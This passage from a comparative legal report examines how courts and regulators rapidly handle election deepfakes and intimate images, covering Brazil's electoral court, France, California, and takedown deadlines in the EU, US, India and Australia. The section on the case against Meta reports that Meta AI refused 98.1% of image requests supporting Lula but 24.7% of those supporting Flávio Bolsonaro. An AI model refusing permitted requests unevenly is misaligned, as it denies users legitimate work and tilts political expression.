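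Hidden promotion was the main complaint in Romania, so a takedown order against a single deepfake would not have solved the problem. Election officials told TikTok to remove some unmarked campaign posts just before the first round, and Romanian authorities later complained that the company had not fully complied. If a judge had ordered TikTok in mid-November to stop promoting the paid videos, under threat of a serious fine, and the evidence had later turned out to be weak, Georgescu would have lost some reach for a week or two. That would have done less harm than annulling an election on weak evidence, which takes away every voter's ballot.

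### How a complaint moves in Brazil

Brazil does much more of this work before the vote. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs national elections, writes binding rules for them and judges disputes about the presidential race. Its seven justices serve two-year terms. Three come from the Supreme Court, two come from the next court down, and two are lawyers. Regional tribunals handle disputes about races for governor and Congress.

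Most complaints about campaign material follow article 96 of Law 9.504/1997. A party, coalition, candidate or electoral prosecutor files the complaint with the evidence and the web address of each post. A single justice can issue an interim order without waiting for a defense. The rest of the case continues under the limits below, some of which come from the court's own procedural rules.

| Step | Time limit |
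|---|---|
| Interim order by one justice | None, but it can come within hours |
| Removal by the platform | Set in the order, normally at least 24 hours |
| Defense | 2 days |
| Opinion from the electoral prosecutors | 1 day |
| Ruling by one justice | 1 day |
| Appeal to the full court | 1 day |
| Reply to the appeal | 1 day |
| Ruling by the full court | 2 days |

This adds up to eight days from the defense to the full court's ruling, and weekends count during the campaign. In exceptional cases, a justice can give a platform less than 24 hours to comply. In the 2022 campaign, the court set deadlines as short as two hours, or one hour around voting day.

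Two kinds of fine back this up. Someone who posts unlawful campaign material online typically risks a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 (about $1,000 to $6,000), an amount a national campaign can treat as an advertising cost. A platform that disobeys an order pays a daily fine, which the justice sets and can raise.

### The rules on synthetic media

An eight-day procedure would still be too short if every case raised a hard question about truth. The TSE has dealt with this partly by writing rules that a judge can apply by looking at the material. These rules are in Resolution 23.610/2019, which the court amended in February 2024 and again in March 2026.

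Article 9-B requires campaign material made or altered with AI to carry a clear label that names the technology. Routine edits, such as improving picture quality or adding a logo, need no label.

Article 9-C, the deepfake ban, prohibits campaigns from using synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person to harm or help a candidate. A candidate who breaks the rule can lose the right to stand or, after winning, the office. Neither a label nor the person's consent is a defense. The judge therefore doesn't have to decide whether the words were false or whether the person agreed to them. But the ban also covers material that deceives nobody. For example, a candidate who cloned her own voice to greet voters in a language she doesn't speak would appear to break it.

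Article 9-D gives platforms a duty of care. They must act against false material that could damage the election without waiting for orders about particular posts.

In the 2026 amendments, the justices unanimously banned posts with altered images or voices of candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). They also prohibited AI providers from suggesting candidates to vote for, even when a user asks.

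A complaint that arrives on the Saturday before a Sunday vote leaves no time for a defense, so the blackout removes most of what the two sides would argue about. The judge only has to establish that a post is new, is synthetic and shows a candidate or public figure. The ban therefore covers labeled jokes as well as forged confessions, a drawback the court accepted in advance.

The amendments also let a judge shift the burden of proof. If a complainant could hardly be expected to prove that a recording is fake, the judge can require the party that published it to show how it was made. The Amsterdam judge placed a similar burden on xAI, but xAI controlled the system. A campaign that made its own video can hand over the project files within the hour, but a newspaper with a genuine recording from an anonymous source may have nothing to hand over, and a politician who really said something embarrassing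 could use the rule against the newspaper.

### The October 2026 election

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ran for reelection against Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and both campaigns went to the TSE often. By September 14, four weeks into the official campaign, an unnamed Brazilian newspaper had used the court's electronic notice board to count 41 decisions to remove material about the two men. Some of these concerned the same item on different platforms or in different broadcast slots. The count is second-hand at best, since it was relayed by Sputnik Brasil's *Mídia* (2026), and Sputnik is a Russian state outlet.

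Most of the 41 had little to do with AI. One order removed posts that tied Lula to a drug gang without proof, and another removed similar posts about Flávio and a rival gang. The court took down a Lula ad because it described Flávio as accused of money laundering without saying that the case had been shelved in 2022. It suspended a Lula campaign song for failing to name his running mate. The AI cases included invented scenes of Flávio with Daniel Vorcaro, a former banker, and a synthetic Jair Bolsonaro asking people to vote for Lula. The court also refused some requests, leaving up Lula ads about Flávio's real dealings with Vorcaro, which it treated as legitimate criticism.

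Single justices made many of these decisions, which the full court could still review. Experts told the newspaper that a post can reach thousands of people before an order arrives. The count does not include the hours between each complaint and order, which would be the most useful figure for anyone designing a body to rule quickly.

Meanwhile, Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, was collecting AI-made posts about the election. It found 554 deepfakes among 920 items, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) reported that the items came from 40 days of campaigning and that only 371 had a label. On October 24, the day before the runoff, The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) put the total at 1,423, with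 54% unlabeled.

If both figures come from the same running tally, the share of posts with labels rose from 40% in the first 920 to about 56% in the 503 that Lupa added later. Campaigns may have been learning the rules, or Lupa may have been finding different posts. Hundreds of posts still broke the labeling rule, and most probably never came before a judge. The 554 deepfakes are not directly comparable with the 41 decisions, which cover a shorter period and only two candidates. Many of the 554 may also have been lawful under the definition the court settled on September 1.

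### The synthetic Jair Bolsonaro

That definition came from a dispute over one video. In late July, Flávio's party showed an AI-generated video of his father at the convention that made Flávio its candidate. According to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026), the simulated Jair Bolsonaro described himself as "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to welcome Flávio with open arms. A three-party federation led by Lula's Workers' Party asked the court to remove the video and punish Flávio for unlawful early campaigning.

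The justices did not agree on what their ban covered. Fuzeira (2026), in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes*, reports that one group wanted a broad ban that would include even small edits to images and sound, to avoid many lawsuits over borderline cases. Others disagreed about penalties, and some thought fines were enough. The justices postponed an August 13 meeting to settle the matter because hearings had run long and some of them had commitments at the Supreme Court, where they also sit. On August 25 the court's deputy chief justice, André Mendonça, was still proposing a legal test, according to Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*. Correio do Povo's *Nunes Marques pauta julgamento de deepfake de Bolsonaro* describes a debate over general standards for AI in campaigns as well as this video.

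The court ruled on September 1, more than five weeks after the convention. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) sets out three votes:

- A deepfake must be realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, and its purpose must be to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statements.
- By 5 votes to 2, the ban applies only to electoral propaganda.
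- By 4 votes to 3, streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn a message of support into early propaganda.

The federation therefore lost its urgent request, also by 4 to 3. The court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, wrote the leading opinion. *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) quotes his argument that support addressed to party members is not necessarily propaganda addressed to voters. Nunes Marques treated the convention as a closed event even though the party had streamed it on YouTube. The dissenters thought the manipulation mattered whether or not anyone explicitly asked for votes.

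The realism requirement is sensible because it should keep crude cartoons and obvious jokes out of court. *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026) describes it as a matter of realism and plausibility. The convention exception is harder to defend because anyone could watch the stream, and supporters could clip the video and share it. *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go* (Ribeiro, 2026) points out that the court defined a deepfake and then allowed the most talked-about one of the election. By contrast, the synthetic Jair who endorsed Lula was taken down.

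Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling on the deepfake ban could affect more than 50 pending actions, including cases about fake endorsements and invented opinion polls. It made sense to answer a question common to these cases in one ruling. But the court took two and a half years after the ban was issued in February 2024 to settle which videos it covered. For the first two weeks of the official campaign, justices were deciding urgent requests without an agreed definition. The court could have worked through hypothetical videos in the spring, when no campaign depended on the answer.

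Brazil's electoral court did make some preparations. In July, it announced a public repository of its disinformation rulings, which helps judges and campaigns find earlier decisions (TSE, 2026). On August 26, it began a campaign with Google to sign candidates up for a YouTube tool that looks for videos using their likeness (Diarra, 2026, *Brazil*). If such tools are reliable, platforms will remove some deepfakes without a judge's involvement.

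Single justices could also still act late in the race. Estado de Minas' *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026) reported on October 21 that Nunes Marques had suspended posts with artificial content after Lula's campaign cited 32 social media profiles. The blackout for the runoff began the next day. Nunes Marques had sided with Flávio in September, which is relevant when either camp accuses the court of bias.

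### The case against Facebook

Anyone can check whether a platform has obeyed a takedown order by opening the link. In October the TSE took on a claim that was harder to check. Lula's coalition accused Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, of limiting the reach of Lula's posts and favoring Flávio. Richter (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* that the coalition's lawyer also complained of ads paid for from abroad and AI-made attack ads. Meta called the accusations false and unfounded. It argued that outside studies of its feeds had ignored differences between the two campaigns' online strategies and overlooked repeat views of the same videos.

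The court granted part of the coalition's urgent request. By October 17, eight days before the runoff, a majority of the justices had voted to order equal treatment, with a fine of R$500,000 for each day of noncompliance, according to iG's *Eleições* (2026). Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze's opinion in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* describes 17 instructions that applied until the end of the runoff. Meta had to stop reducing the distribution of either side's political content, except where the law allowed it, and take down new synthetic content during the blackout. It also had to finish investigating 255 accounts that the coalition called inauthentic, check the labels on 1,204 posts, and have humans review restrictions on the campaigns' ad accounts. Meta AI, its chatbot and image generator, had to treat requests about the two candidates by the same standard.

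Meta complied with part of the order. It lifted mistaken restrictions on the coalition's ad account, delivered the paid promotion the coalition had bought but not received, and checked the 1,204 posts. It acted after the deadline on the suspicious accounts and on ads from people who had no right to buy them. Bellizze found that Meta only partly followed other instructions. About a fifth of the records in its report on suspended ads were incomplete, and it did not prove that it had fixed the labeling of synthetic content or switched off paid promotion on time. Meta never sent the progress report the court wanted within 48 hours. A consolidated report arrived after the runoff, too late to help enforce the order.

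The most striking evidence came from Meta's own figures. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* (Macia, 2026) reports that, before the company made corrections, Meta AI had refused 98.1% of image requests supporting Lula and 24.7% of those supporting Flávio. Bellizze accepted that Meta had tried to narrow the gap but found no proof that the gap had closed. The figures alone cannot show why it arose. It could reflect a deliberate choice, a badly designed filter for sitting presidents or a difference in what the two sides' supporters requested.

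Bellizze could not settle this because the article 96 procedure does not allow expert examination, complex technical evidence or lengthy fact-finding. A complaint must include proof that shows the violation immediately. He checked compliance from the documents in the file, including sealed ones, without a technical inspection, but he did not treat Meta's own list of completed tasks as binding. He held that a finding of deliberate favoritism would require robust proof of intent, which he could not establish in such a fast and limited procedure.

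Sixteen days after the runoff, on November 10, the other six justices joined his opinion, and the court fined Meta R$7.5 million, made up of three days at R$500,000 and six days at R$1 million. Bellizze justified the fine by saying that Meta was late, complied only in part, and answered with English-language reports, aggregate figures and general assurances that the court could not easily check. He refused the coalition's requests to raise the fine to R$10 million and to find Meta in contempt. The court has not decided the broader question of whether Meta favored a candidate and has set no date for doing so.

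The fine was reasonable, because a court can still punish a company for failing to explain its recommendation system when nobody can inspect the system in a week. Kenya's Supreme Court did much the same when the election commission would not fully open its servers. But the fine came too late to affect the runoff, and Meta earns R$7.5 million (about $1.5 million) in less than five minutes. The Brazilian justices also kept the technical documents about Meta's algorithms sealed, so Lula's lawyers could not test them. An independent expert with access to those documents in October might have found out whether the problem was real in time to correct it.

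### France's 48-hour judge

French judges have even less time and much less to decide. A December 2018 law lets prosecutors, parties, candidates or anyone else with a legal interest go to a Paris court in the three months before a national election. The judge has 48 hours to rule, and so does the appeal court. The judge can order a platform or hosting company to take any necessary and proportionate measure to stop false claims from spreading.

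The French law covers only claims that are inaccurate or misleading, likely to distort the vote, and spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. Before it took effect, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations. The Council also required both the falsity and the risk to the vote to be manifest, so a judge, who has 48 hours to rule, can act only in obvious cases.

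The first test came in May 2019, shortly before the European Parliament elections. The interior minister, Christophe Castaner, had tweeted that May Day protesters had attacked a Paris hospital and its staff. Two Communist politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked the court to make Twitter remove the tweet, largely to expose what they saw as flaws in a law that Castaner's government had promoted. Protesters had entered the hospital grounds, but the evidence did not support the claim of an attack.

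The judge refused on May 17. He found that the tweet was exaggerated but not a pure invention, and that nobody had shown that bots or paid promotion had spread it. People had also contested it immediately, so voters could hear both sides and decide for themselves. The ruling is defensible, and it kept a judge from deleting a minister's words nine days before an election. It also shows how limited the procedure is, because a convincing deepfake that spread through ordinary people believing and sharing it would not meet the requirement of artificial or automated distribution, even if it were entirely false. The procedure has been used little since.

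### Kohls v. Bonta

Brazil's rules would be very hard to reproduce in the United States. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody campaign ad, labeled as such, that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris call herself the "ultimate diversity hire." Elon Musk shared it without the label, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said in response that such videos should be illegal. On September 17 Newsom signed a package of election deepfake laws, and Kohls sued the same day. He later joined Mary Franson's challenge to Minnesota's ban.

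Two of the laws tried to create quick remedies. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content with malice, generally in the 120 days before a vote. Anyone who received the content could sue for an order against it, and courts had to give such cases priority. Parody was lawful only with a disclaimer. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report and to label other content. Candidates and officials could go to court if a platform did not respond to their report within 36 hours.

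Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, 15 days after Kohls sued. The first fast order therefore favored the speaker, although the state had designed its fast procedure for people who wanted speech removed. Mendez accepted that deepfakes posed real risks to elections, but because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to address those risks. He found that the law reached well beyond falsehoods that cause a recognized legal harm, such as defamation, and that candidates could answer a misleading video with their own speech. The disclaimer rule was also unworkable because it required text as large as the largest text in the video, which in Kohls's case would have filled the screen. Mendez left in place only a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio recordings.

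In August 2025 he ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Because of that conflict, he did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. Under these rulings, a state cannot readily make platforms remove election deepfakes, and a ban on posting them must be narrow enough to survive the strictest constitutional test.

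Mendez's reasoning is weakest where he trusts candidates to counter deepfakes with their own speech. Harris had more than three months and a national press corps to help her respond to a video labeled as parody. A candidate for county office who hears a forged confession on Saturday night has neither. Yet a law broad enough to help that candidate could also cover Kohls's video. Brazil's law probably would, because it bans realistic clones of a candidate's voice in campaign propaganda, even if they are labeled.

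An American judge would have a stronger legal basis to act in a case about voting itself. On January 21, 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary two days later. Investigators could treat that as voter suppression without judging anyone's political opinions. On February 6, two weeks after the primary, the state's attorney general named the companies believed to be behind the calls.

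## What happens when platforms must remove material within hours?

California's 72-hour rule for election deepfakes failed because it conflicted with a federal statute. Congress can override its own statutes, and it has set a shorter deadline for sexual images. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image once the person shown in it asks. The Act covers genuine photographs and "digital forgeries", which are images that were made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones.

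Many states let victims sue the person who made or shared a deepfake. Kadri and West, in *Deepfake Torts* (2025), surveyed deepfake legislation in all 50 states and found that such lawsuits work poorly when creators are anonymous or images spread to huge audiences. Requiring platforms to remove images avoids part of this problem, because a platform can delete an image without knowing who made it.

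### The main deadlines

| System | Who decides | What starts the clock | Deadline | Uploader heard? | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, terrorist content | National authority | Removal order | 1 hour | Only afterwards | Up to 4% of turnover for systematic breaches | Courts of the issuing country; quick review of cross-border orders |
| US, intimate images | Platform | Valid request | 48 hours | Not required | Up to $53,088 per violation | None in the Act |
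| India, unlawful content | Court or government official | Order or official notice | 3 hours | Not required | Loss of immunity for users' posts | Courts |
| India, intimate images and impersonation | Platform | Complaint | 2 hours | Not required | Loss of immunity for users' posts | Government-appointed appeal committee; courts |
| UK, intimate images (as announced) | Platform | Report | 48 hours | Not specified | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or blocking | Not specified |
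| Australia, several kinds of harmful content | eSafety Commissioner | Removal notice | 24 hours, unless the notice allows longer | Only afterwards | A$825,000 for a company at 2025 rates | Administrative Review Tribunal; Federal Court |

Australia's system has operated since January 2022 and the EU's since June 2022. India's deadlines took effect on February 20, 2026, and the American deadline on May 19, 2026. The British government announced its rule in February 2026 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, so that row describes a proposal that is not known to be in force. The Online Safety Act 2023 already required British platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they knew about it, but it set no deadline in hours.

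In the EU and Australia, an official decides that the material is unlawful before the platform has to act. Under the American Act and India's two-hour rule, a complaint alone starts the time limit. This can be faster than going to any rapid body, but no court or agency reviews the material before the deadline, so the platform has to judge it alone.

The deadlines differ widely in how much harm they can prevent. With the earlier example's invented half-life of six hours, an order could prevent 89% of the harm after one hour, 79% after two, about 6% after 24 and 0.4% after 48. In some real cases, harm spreads at least that fast. In January 2024, one X post containing sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before it came down. A platform could have left it up for another 31 hours and still met the American deadline. As in the PJS case, late removal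 can still limit further distress.

### When an official decides first

Suppose a French authority finds an AI-made video, hosted by a company in Ireland, that urges viewers to attack a railway station. Under the European Union's regulation on terrorist content, the authority sends the host an order with the video's exact web address, a time stamp, an electronic signature and the reasons the video counts as terrorist content. If the authority has never sent this host an order, it must explain the procedure at least 12 hours in advance, except in an emergency.

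The host has one hour after receiving the order to remove the video or block it throughout the EU. If the order contains an obvious error or too little information, the host can ask for clarification, and the hour starts when the answer arrives. The standard order form, Malta Police Force's *Annex I Removal Order* (2026), also requires the host to preserve the video and related data for six months. Police can then use the video as evidence, and the host can restore it if the order was a mistake.

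The French authority sends a copy of the order to its Irish counterpart, which has 72 hours to review it on its own initiative. The uploader and the host also have 48 hours after learning of the order to demand a review, and the Irish authority must then answer within 72 hours. If it finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order lapses and the host must restore the video immediately.

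This second review is a good feature, and it is much faster than the appeals in Garcia's case or the Dutch newspaper's. But a journalist whose report on an attack is taken down on Monday might not get it back until Saturday, even though the regulation exempts journalism, research and art. Orders within a single country get no such review. Anyone who wants to challenge an order in court must also do so in the country that issued it, so an Irish journalist would have to contest a French order in France.

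EU countries issued more than 3,400 of these orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), reporting on a European Commission evaluation. As of April 2025, platforms had removed the content in 92% of cases, but that figure does not measure how often they met the one-hour deadline. An earlier Commission report, reproduced by EU Monitor, counted at least 349 orders from only six countries by the end of 2023, so their use has grown a great deal.

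While issuing the 3,400 orders, authorities also sent almost 190,000 referrals, or about 55 for every order. A referral asks a platform to remove material voluntarily. The platform does not have to act within an hour, but a referral also lacks the reasons and the court challenge that come with an order. Authorities therefore seek most removals without the regulation's safeguards. Those safeguards are especially important for the people most affected by mistakes. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers.

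Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can send removal notices to the person who posted an image as well as to the platform. Anthony Rotondo posted sexual deepfakes of well-known Australian women on a site called MrDeepFakes. The commissioner sent him a removal notice with a one-day deadline, and he replied that it meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. The commissioner took him to the Federal Court in 2023, and about two years later, in September 2025, the court ordered him to pay a penalty of A$343,500.

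Reversing a mistaken removal order can take more than a year. In March 2024, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove a post in which a Canadian campaigner, Chris Elston, misgendered an Australian transgender man. The Administrative Review Tribunal set the order aside in July 2025, more than 15 months later, because the post did not meet the legal test for adult cyber abuse. Having an official decide before a post is removed therefore only partly protects the uploader. Someone also needs to review the official's decisions at a similar speed.

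### When a complaint starts the clock

Suppose a student finds an AI-made nude image of herself on an American forum and requests its removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act at nine on Monday morning. Her request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith it was published without consent. A representative can send it for her. The forum must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than nine on Wednesday morning. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

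The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these duties, recommends that the forum give each request a tracking number and accept requests from people without an account. If the image is still up on Wednesday, the student can complain on a government website, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. But once the forum has missed its deadline, the Act does not require the FTC to rule on her image by any deadline, and its removal provisions do not let her sue the forum.

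The platform need not contact the person who posted the image, and the removal provisions include no appeal and no penalty for a false request. American copyright law also relies on private complaints, but it lets an uploader object by sending a counter-notice. Unless the complainant sues, the host then normally restores the material within 10 to 14 business days, which would be far too slow for a campaign video.

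It is also unclear how much the platform has to judge. *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, describes two readings of a "valid" request. Under the first, a request is valid once it contains everything on the list, so the platform must remove the image without checking whether the claim is true. Under the second, the image must actually be a nonconsensual intimate image, and the platform has 48 hours to determine whether it is. That may mean deciding whether someone consented, later withdrew consent, or agreed to one use but not another.

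The second reading fits better with the Act's protection for platforms. A platform is not liable for removing material in good faith if the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later turns out to be lawful. This protection would be odd if platforms never had to look at the circumstances. But a cautious platform will tend to behave as if the first reading were correct, because removing too much does it very little harm.

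A rough calculation shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose a post is worth $1 to the platform and the FTC imposes the maximum penalty of $53,088 for one in every thousand justified requests that the platform ignores. Ignoring a justified request then costs about $53 on average, so the platform saves money by removing any post with more than about a 2% chance of being unlawful. If the FTC penalized every failure, the threshold would be about 0.002%. A judge using Posner's formula would also count the harm to the uploader, which the platform has little reason to consider.

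Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship." The Act's wording gives this objection some support. Its criminal provisions exclude genuine images of adults that depict a matter of public concern, but its removal provisions have no such exception. A politician could therefore request the removal of a newsworthy photograph, and the platform would have two days to decide whether the request was proper.

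Even so, a removal deadline that starts with a complaint is easier to defend for sexual images than for most other content. A mistaken removal usually does the public little harm, and the person in the image is usually the best witness to whether she consented. For an election deepfake, the person complaining may be a politician who wants to hide something she really said. The platform would then have to decide a political dispute with no evidence except her word.

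India gives platforms two hours after a complaint to remove material showing nudity or sexual acts, but the rule also covers electronic impersonation, including "artificially morphed images" of the complainant. A politician could try to use it against a cartoonish face swap. The 2026 rules exempt routine editing from their labeling requirements for synthetic media, but two hours is too short to assess whether a video is satire, especially for a small platform without overnight staff. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its immunity for what users post, which could cost it far more than a fine.

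The three-hour deadline, which was 36 hours until February 2026, applies once a court or an authorized official has declared content unlawful. Officials send many of their notices through Sahyog, a government portal. The shorter deadline gives the platform less time to notice a mistake and ask a court to suspend the notice, without making the official's decision any more careful.

Britain's proposal is closer to the American model, but the government also wants victims to need to report an image only once. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was considering a system that would automatically detect later uploads. If it worked, the student would not have to send a new request every time someone reposted the image.

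### The first enforcement of the American Act

According to the FTC (2026), its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, TikTok, Apple and Discord, the week before the May 19 deadline to prepare them for the agency's new role. The agency opened its complaint website on May 19.

The first warnings went to smaller and less reputable services. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC told the 12 sites to comply immediately or face legal action. An FTC template letter dated May 20 (FTC, 2026) gave recipients 48 hours to contact the agency about their plans. It identified the lack of a process for requesting removal as a potential violation, but stated that the letter was not a formal finding. According to ZwillGen, the agency's work on the platform duties as of early July consisted of guidance and warning letters.

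Such letters are cheap and quick, and a company with American offices and a reputation to protect may comply at once. They are a weaker threat to an anonymous operator abroad. The removal duty is also poorly suited to nudification services, because a site could create the required complaint form, delete each image a victim finds, and keep making new ones for customers. Minnesota's ban, which xAI failed to have suspended, goes further because it targets the function that produces the images.

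Criminal enforcement started earlier because the Act's criminal provisions applied as soon as the president signed it in May 2025. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, an account by a campaign group that lobbied for the law, describes the first conviction, that of James Strahler, who pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had harassed his victims with calls and messages. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security later seized two web domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, for publishing sexual deepfakes. Criminal law can punish the people responsible, but its timing depends on investigators rather than on when a victim makes a request.

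### Why one order does not remove every copy

An EU order must identify each item by its exact web address. This protects lawful speech, because nobody has to guess what the order covers. But anyone who saved a removed video can upload it again at a new address, where the order does not apply.

People can make far more copies of popular material than officials could list. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, catching 1.2 million of them during upload. The company also found more than 800 visibly different versions, because people had cropped the video, filmed it off a screen or edited it in other ways.

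Platforms catch copies by hashing, which turns a file into a short string that can be used to identify it. A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies very reliably, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. A perceptual hash is designed to change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces an image to a 256-bit hash. The hashes of two unrelated images differ in about half their bits, and platforms commonly treat a difference of 31 bits or fewer as a match. A higher limit catches more edited copies but also wrongly flags more images.

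The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers "known identical copies" without defining "identical". A file with the same cryptographic hash plainly qualifies, but a cropped or mirrored one may not. Excluding altered copies would make the duty easy to evade, while including them would require platforms to judge how much an image can change before it becomes a different image. The statute also requires only reasonable efforts to remove copies, and each request binds only the platform that receives it.

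The FTC's guidance encourages platforms to go further by hashing the material they remove, so that it does not reappear, and sharing the hashes. It recommends a service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for images of minors, and StopNCII.org for images of adults. StopNCII creates the hash on the victim's device, so she does not have to send the image to anyone. Participating companies can then look for the image without waiting for her to find every copy. Companies that do not participate, including many sites that specialize in such images, are not covered.

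European courts can also order a platform to look for copies. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insulting comment about her and anything like it. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may order the removal of identical copies, whoever posts them. The order may also cover "equivalent" posts that convey essentially the same message, as long as the platform does not have to assess each one independently. In practice, the judge has to describe the forbidden content precisely enough for software to find it.

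Using matching software to remove copies works well for sexual images, which rarely become lawful when someone else posts them, but less well for political or violent material. A fact-checker may show the same frames as the person spreading the lie, and a news report may include a clip from a terrorist video. The software can't distinguish these uses by matching the images. An order covering copies of an election deepfake would therefore need an exception for reporting and criticism, and people to apply it.

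Hashing also does not help against a newly generated image. Someone with a photograph of the student can use an AI service to make another fake, which will not match the first image's hash. She then needs an order against the service or the person using it.

### The limits of territory

The eSafety Commissioner's dispute with X in 2024 tested whether an urgent order could require a platform to remove material worldwide. On April 15, a 16-year-old stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a livestreamed service in Wakeley, a suburb of Sydney. The bishop survived. The next day, the commissioner ordered X to remove the video from 65 web addresses within 24 hours.

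X blocked those posts in Australia, but Australians could still see them through a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The commissioner considered the block inadequate and asked the Federal Court to intervene. On April 22, after a hearing at short notice, Justice Geoffrey Kennett issued an interim order requiring X to hide the posts from users worldwide. X kept only its Australian block in place.

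On May 13, after hearing fuller arguments, Kennett refused to extend the order. Australia's Online Safety Act allowed the commissioner to require "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and treated it as removed once users in Australia could no longer reach it. Kennett did not consider removing the posts worldwide a reasonable step, even though it would have closed the VPN gap, because it would have let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see. He gave weight to comity, the respect that countries owe to one another's laws. He also had evidence that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce such an order. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

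In eSafety Commissioner v X Corp, the regulator got an interim order quickly, but the order was harder to justify. For three weeks it applied worldwide to stop a minority of Australians from using a workaround. Kennett's later ruling matched the remedy more closely to Australia's interest. A court can avoid this argument by limiting its order to its own country from the start, and the platform can then comply within hours with tools it already has.

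Because the block applied only in Australia, people elsewhere could still watch the Wakeley video. In July 2024, Axel Rudakubana searched X for it minutes before leaving home to attack a children's dance class in Southport, England, where he killed three girls. Nobody can show that the video caused the attack, and he had looked at plenty of other violent material. A British authority would have had to act separately to restrict what he saw in England.

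Courts elsewhere have claimed wider powers. The EU's Court of Justice held in Glawischnig-Piesczek that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, as long as the order respects international law. In Google v Equustek (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an interim order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Within five months, a federal judge in California blocked its enforcement in the United States. A worldwide order's usefulness depends on whether the platform is willing to comply, or courts where it has staff and money are willing to enforce the order.

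The American domain seizures reached further because they targeted the sites' addresses. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported them in June. An American company runs the registry for .com addresses, so US authorities can take one offline for visitors in every country. But the files stay on the operator's server, and the operator can put them back online under an address the United States does not control.

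## Which standing bodies already settle disputes in hours or weeks?

A removal deadline sets when a platform must act, but someone still has to decide who is right. Courts can do that quickly when they make an exception for an urgent case. A few other bodies routinely decide disputes quickly, so they already have the forms, staff and rules when a complaint arrives. Some of them handle online content, but the quickest handle disputes involving Olympic athletes and builders' claims for payment.

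| Body | Who decides | Standard of proof | Time to a decision | Caseload | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia (intimate images) | One member, whom the provincial government appoints | More likely than not | 58 days on average | 148 claims closed in 2024–25 | Judicial review |
| Online Safety Commission, Singapore | A commissioner | Reason to suspect | No deadline | No public figures found | Reconsideration, then an appeal panel |
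| Oversight Board (Meta) | A panel of the Board's members | No formal standard | 90 days, or 2 to 30 days if expedited | 53 decisions in 2023 | None outside the Board |
| Article 21 bodies, EU | Private reviewers with a regulator's certificate | Varies by body | 90 days, or 180 if complex | About 1,800 disputes in half a year | Decisions do not bind; courts stay open |
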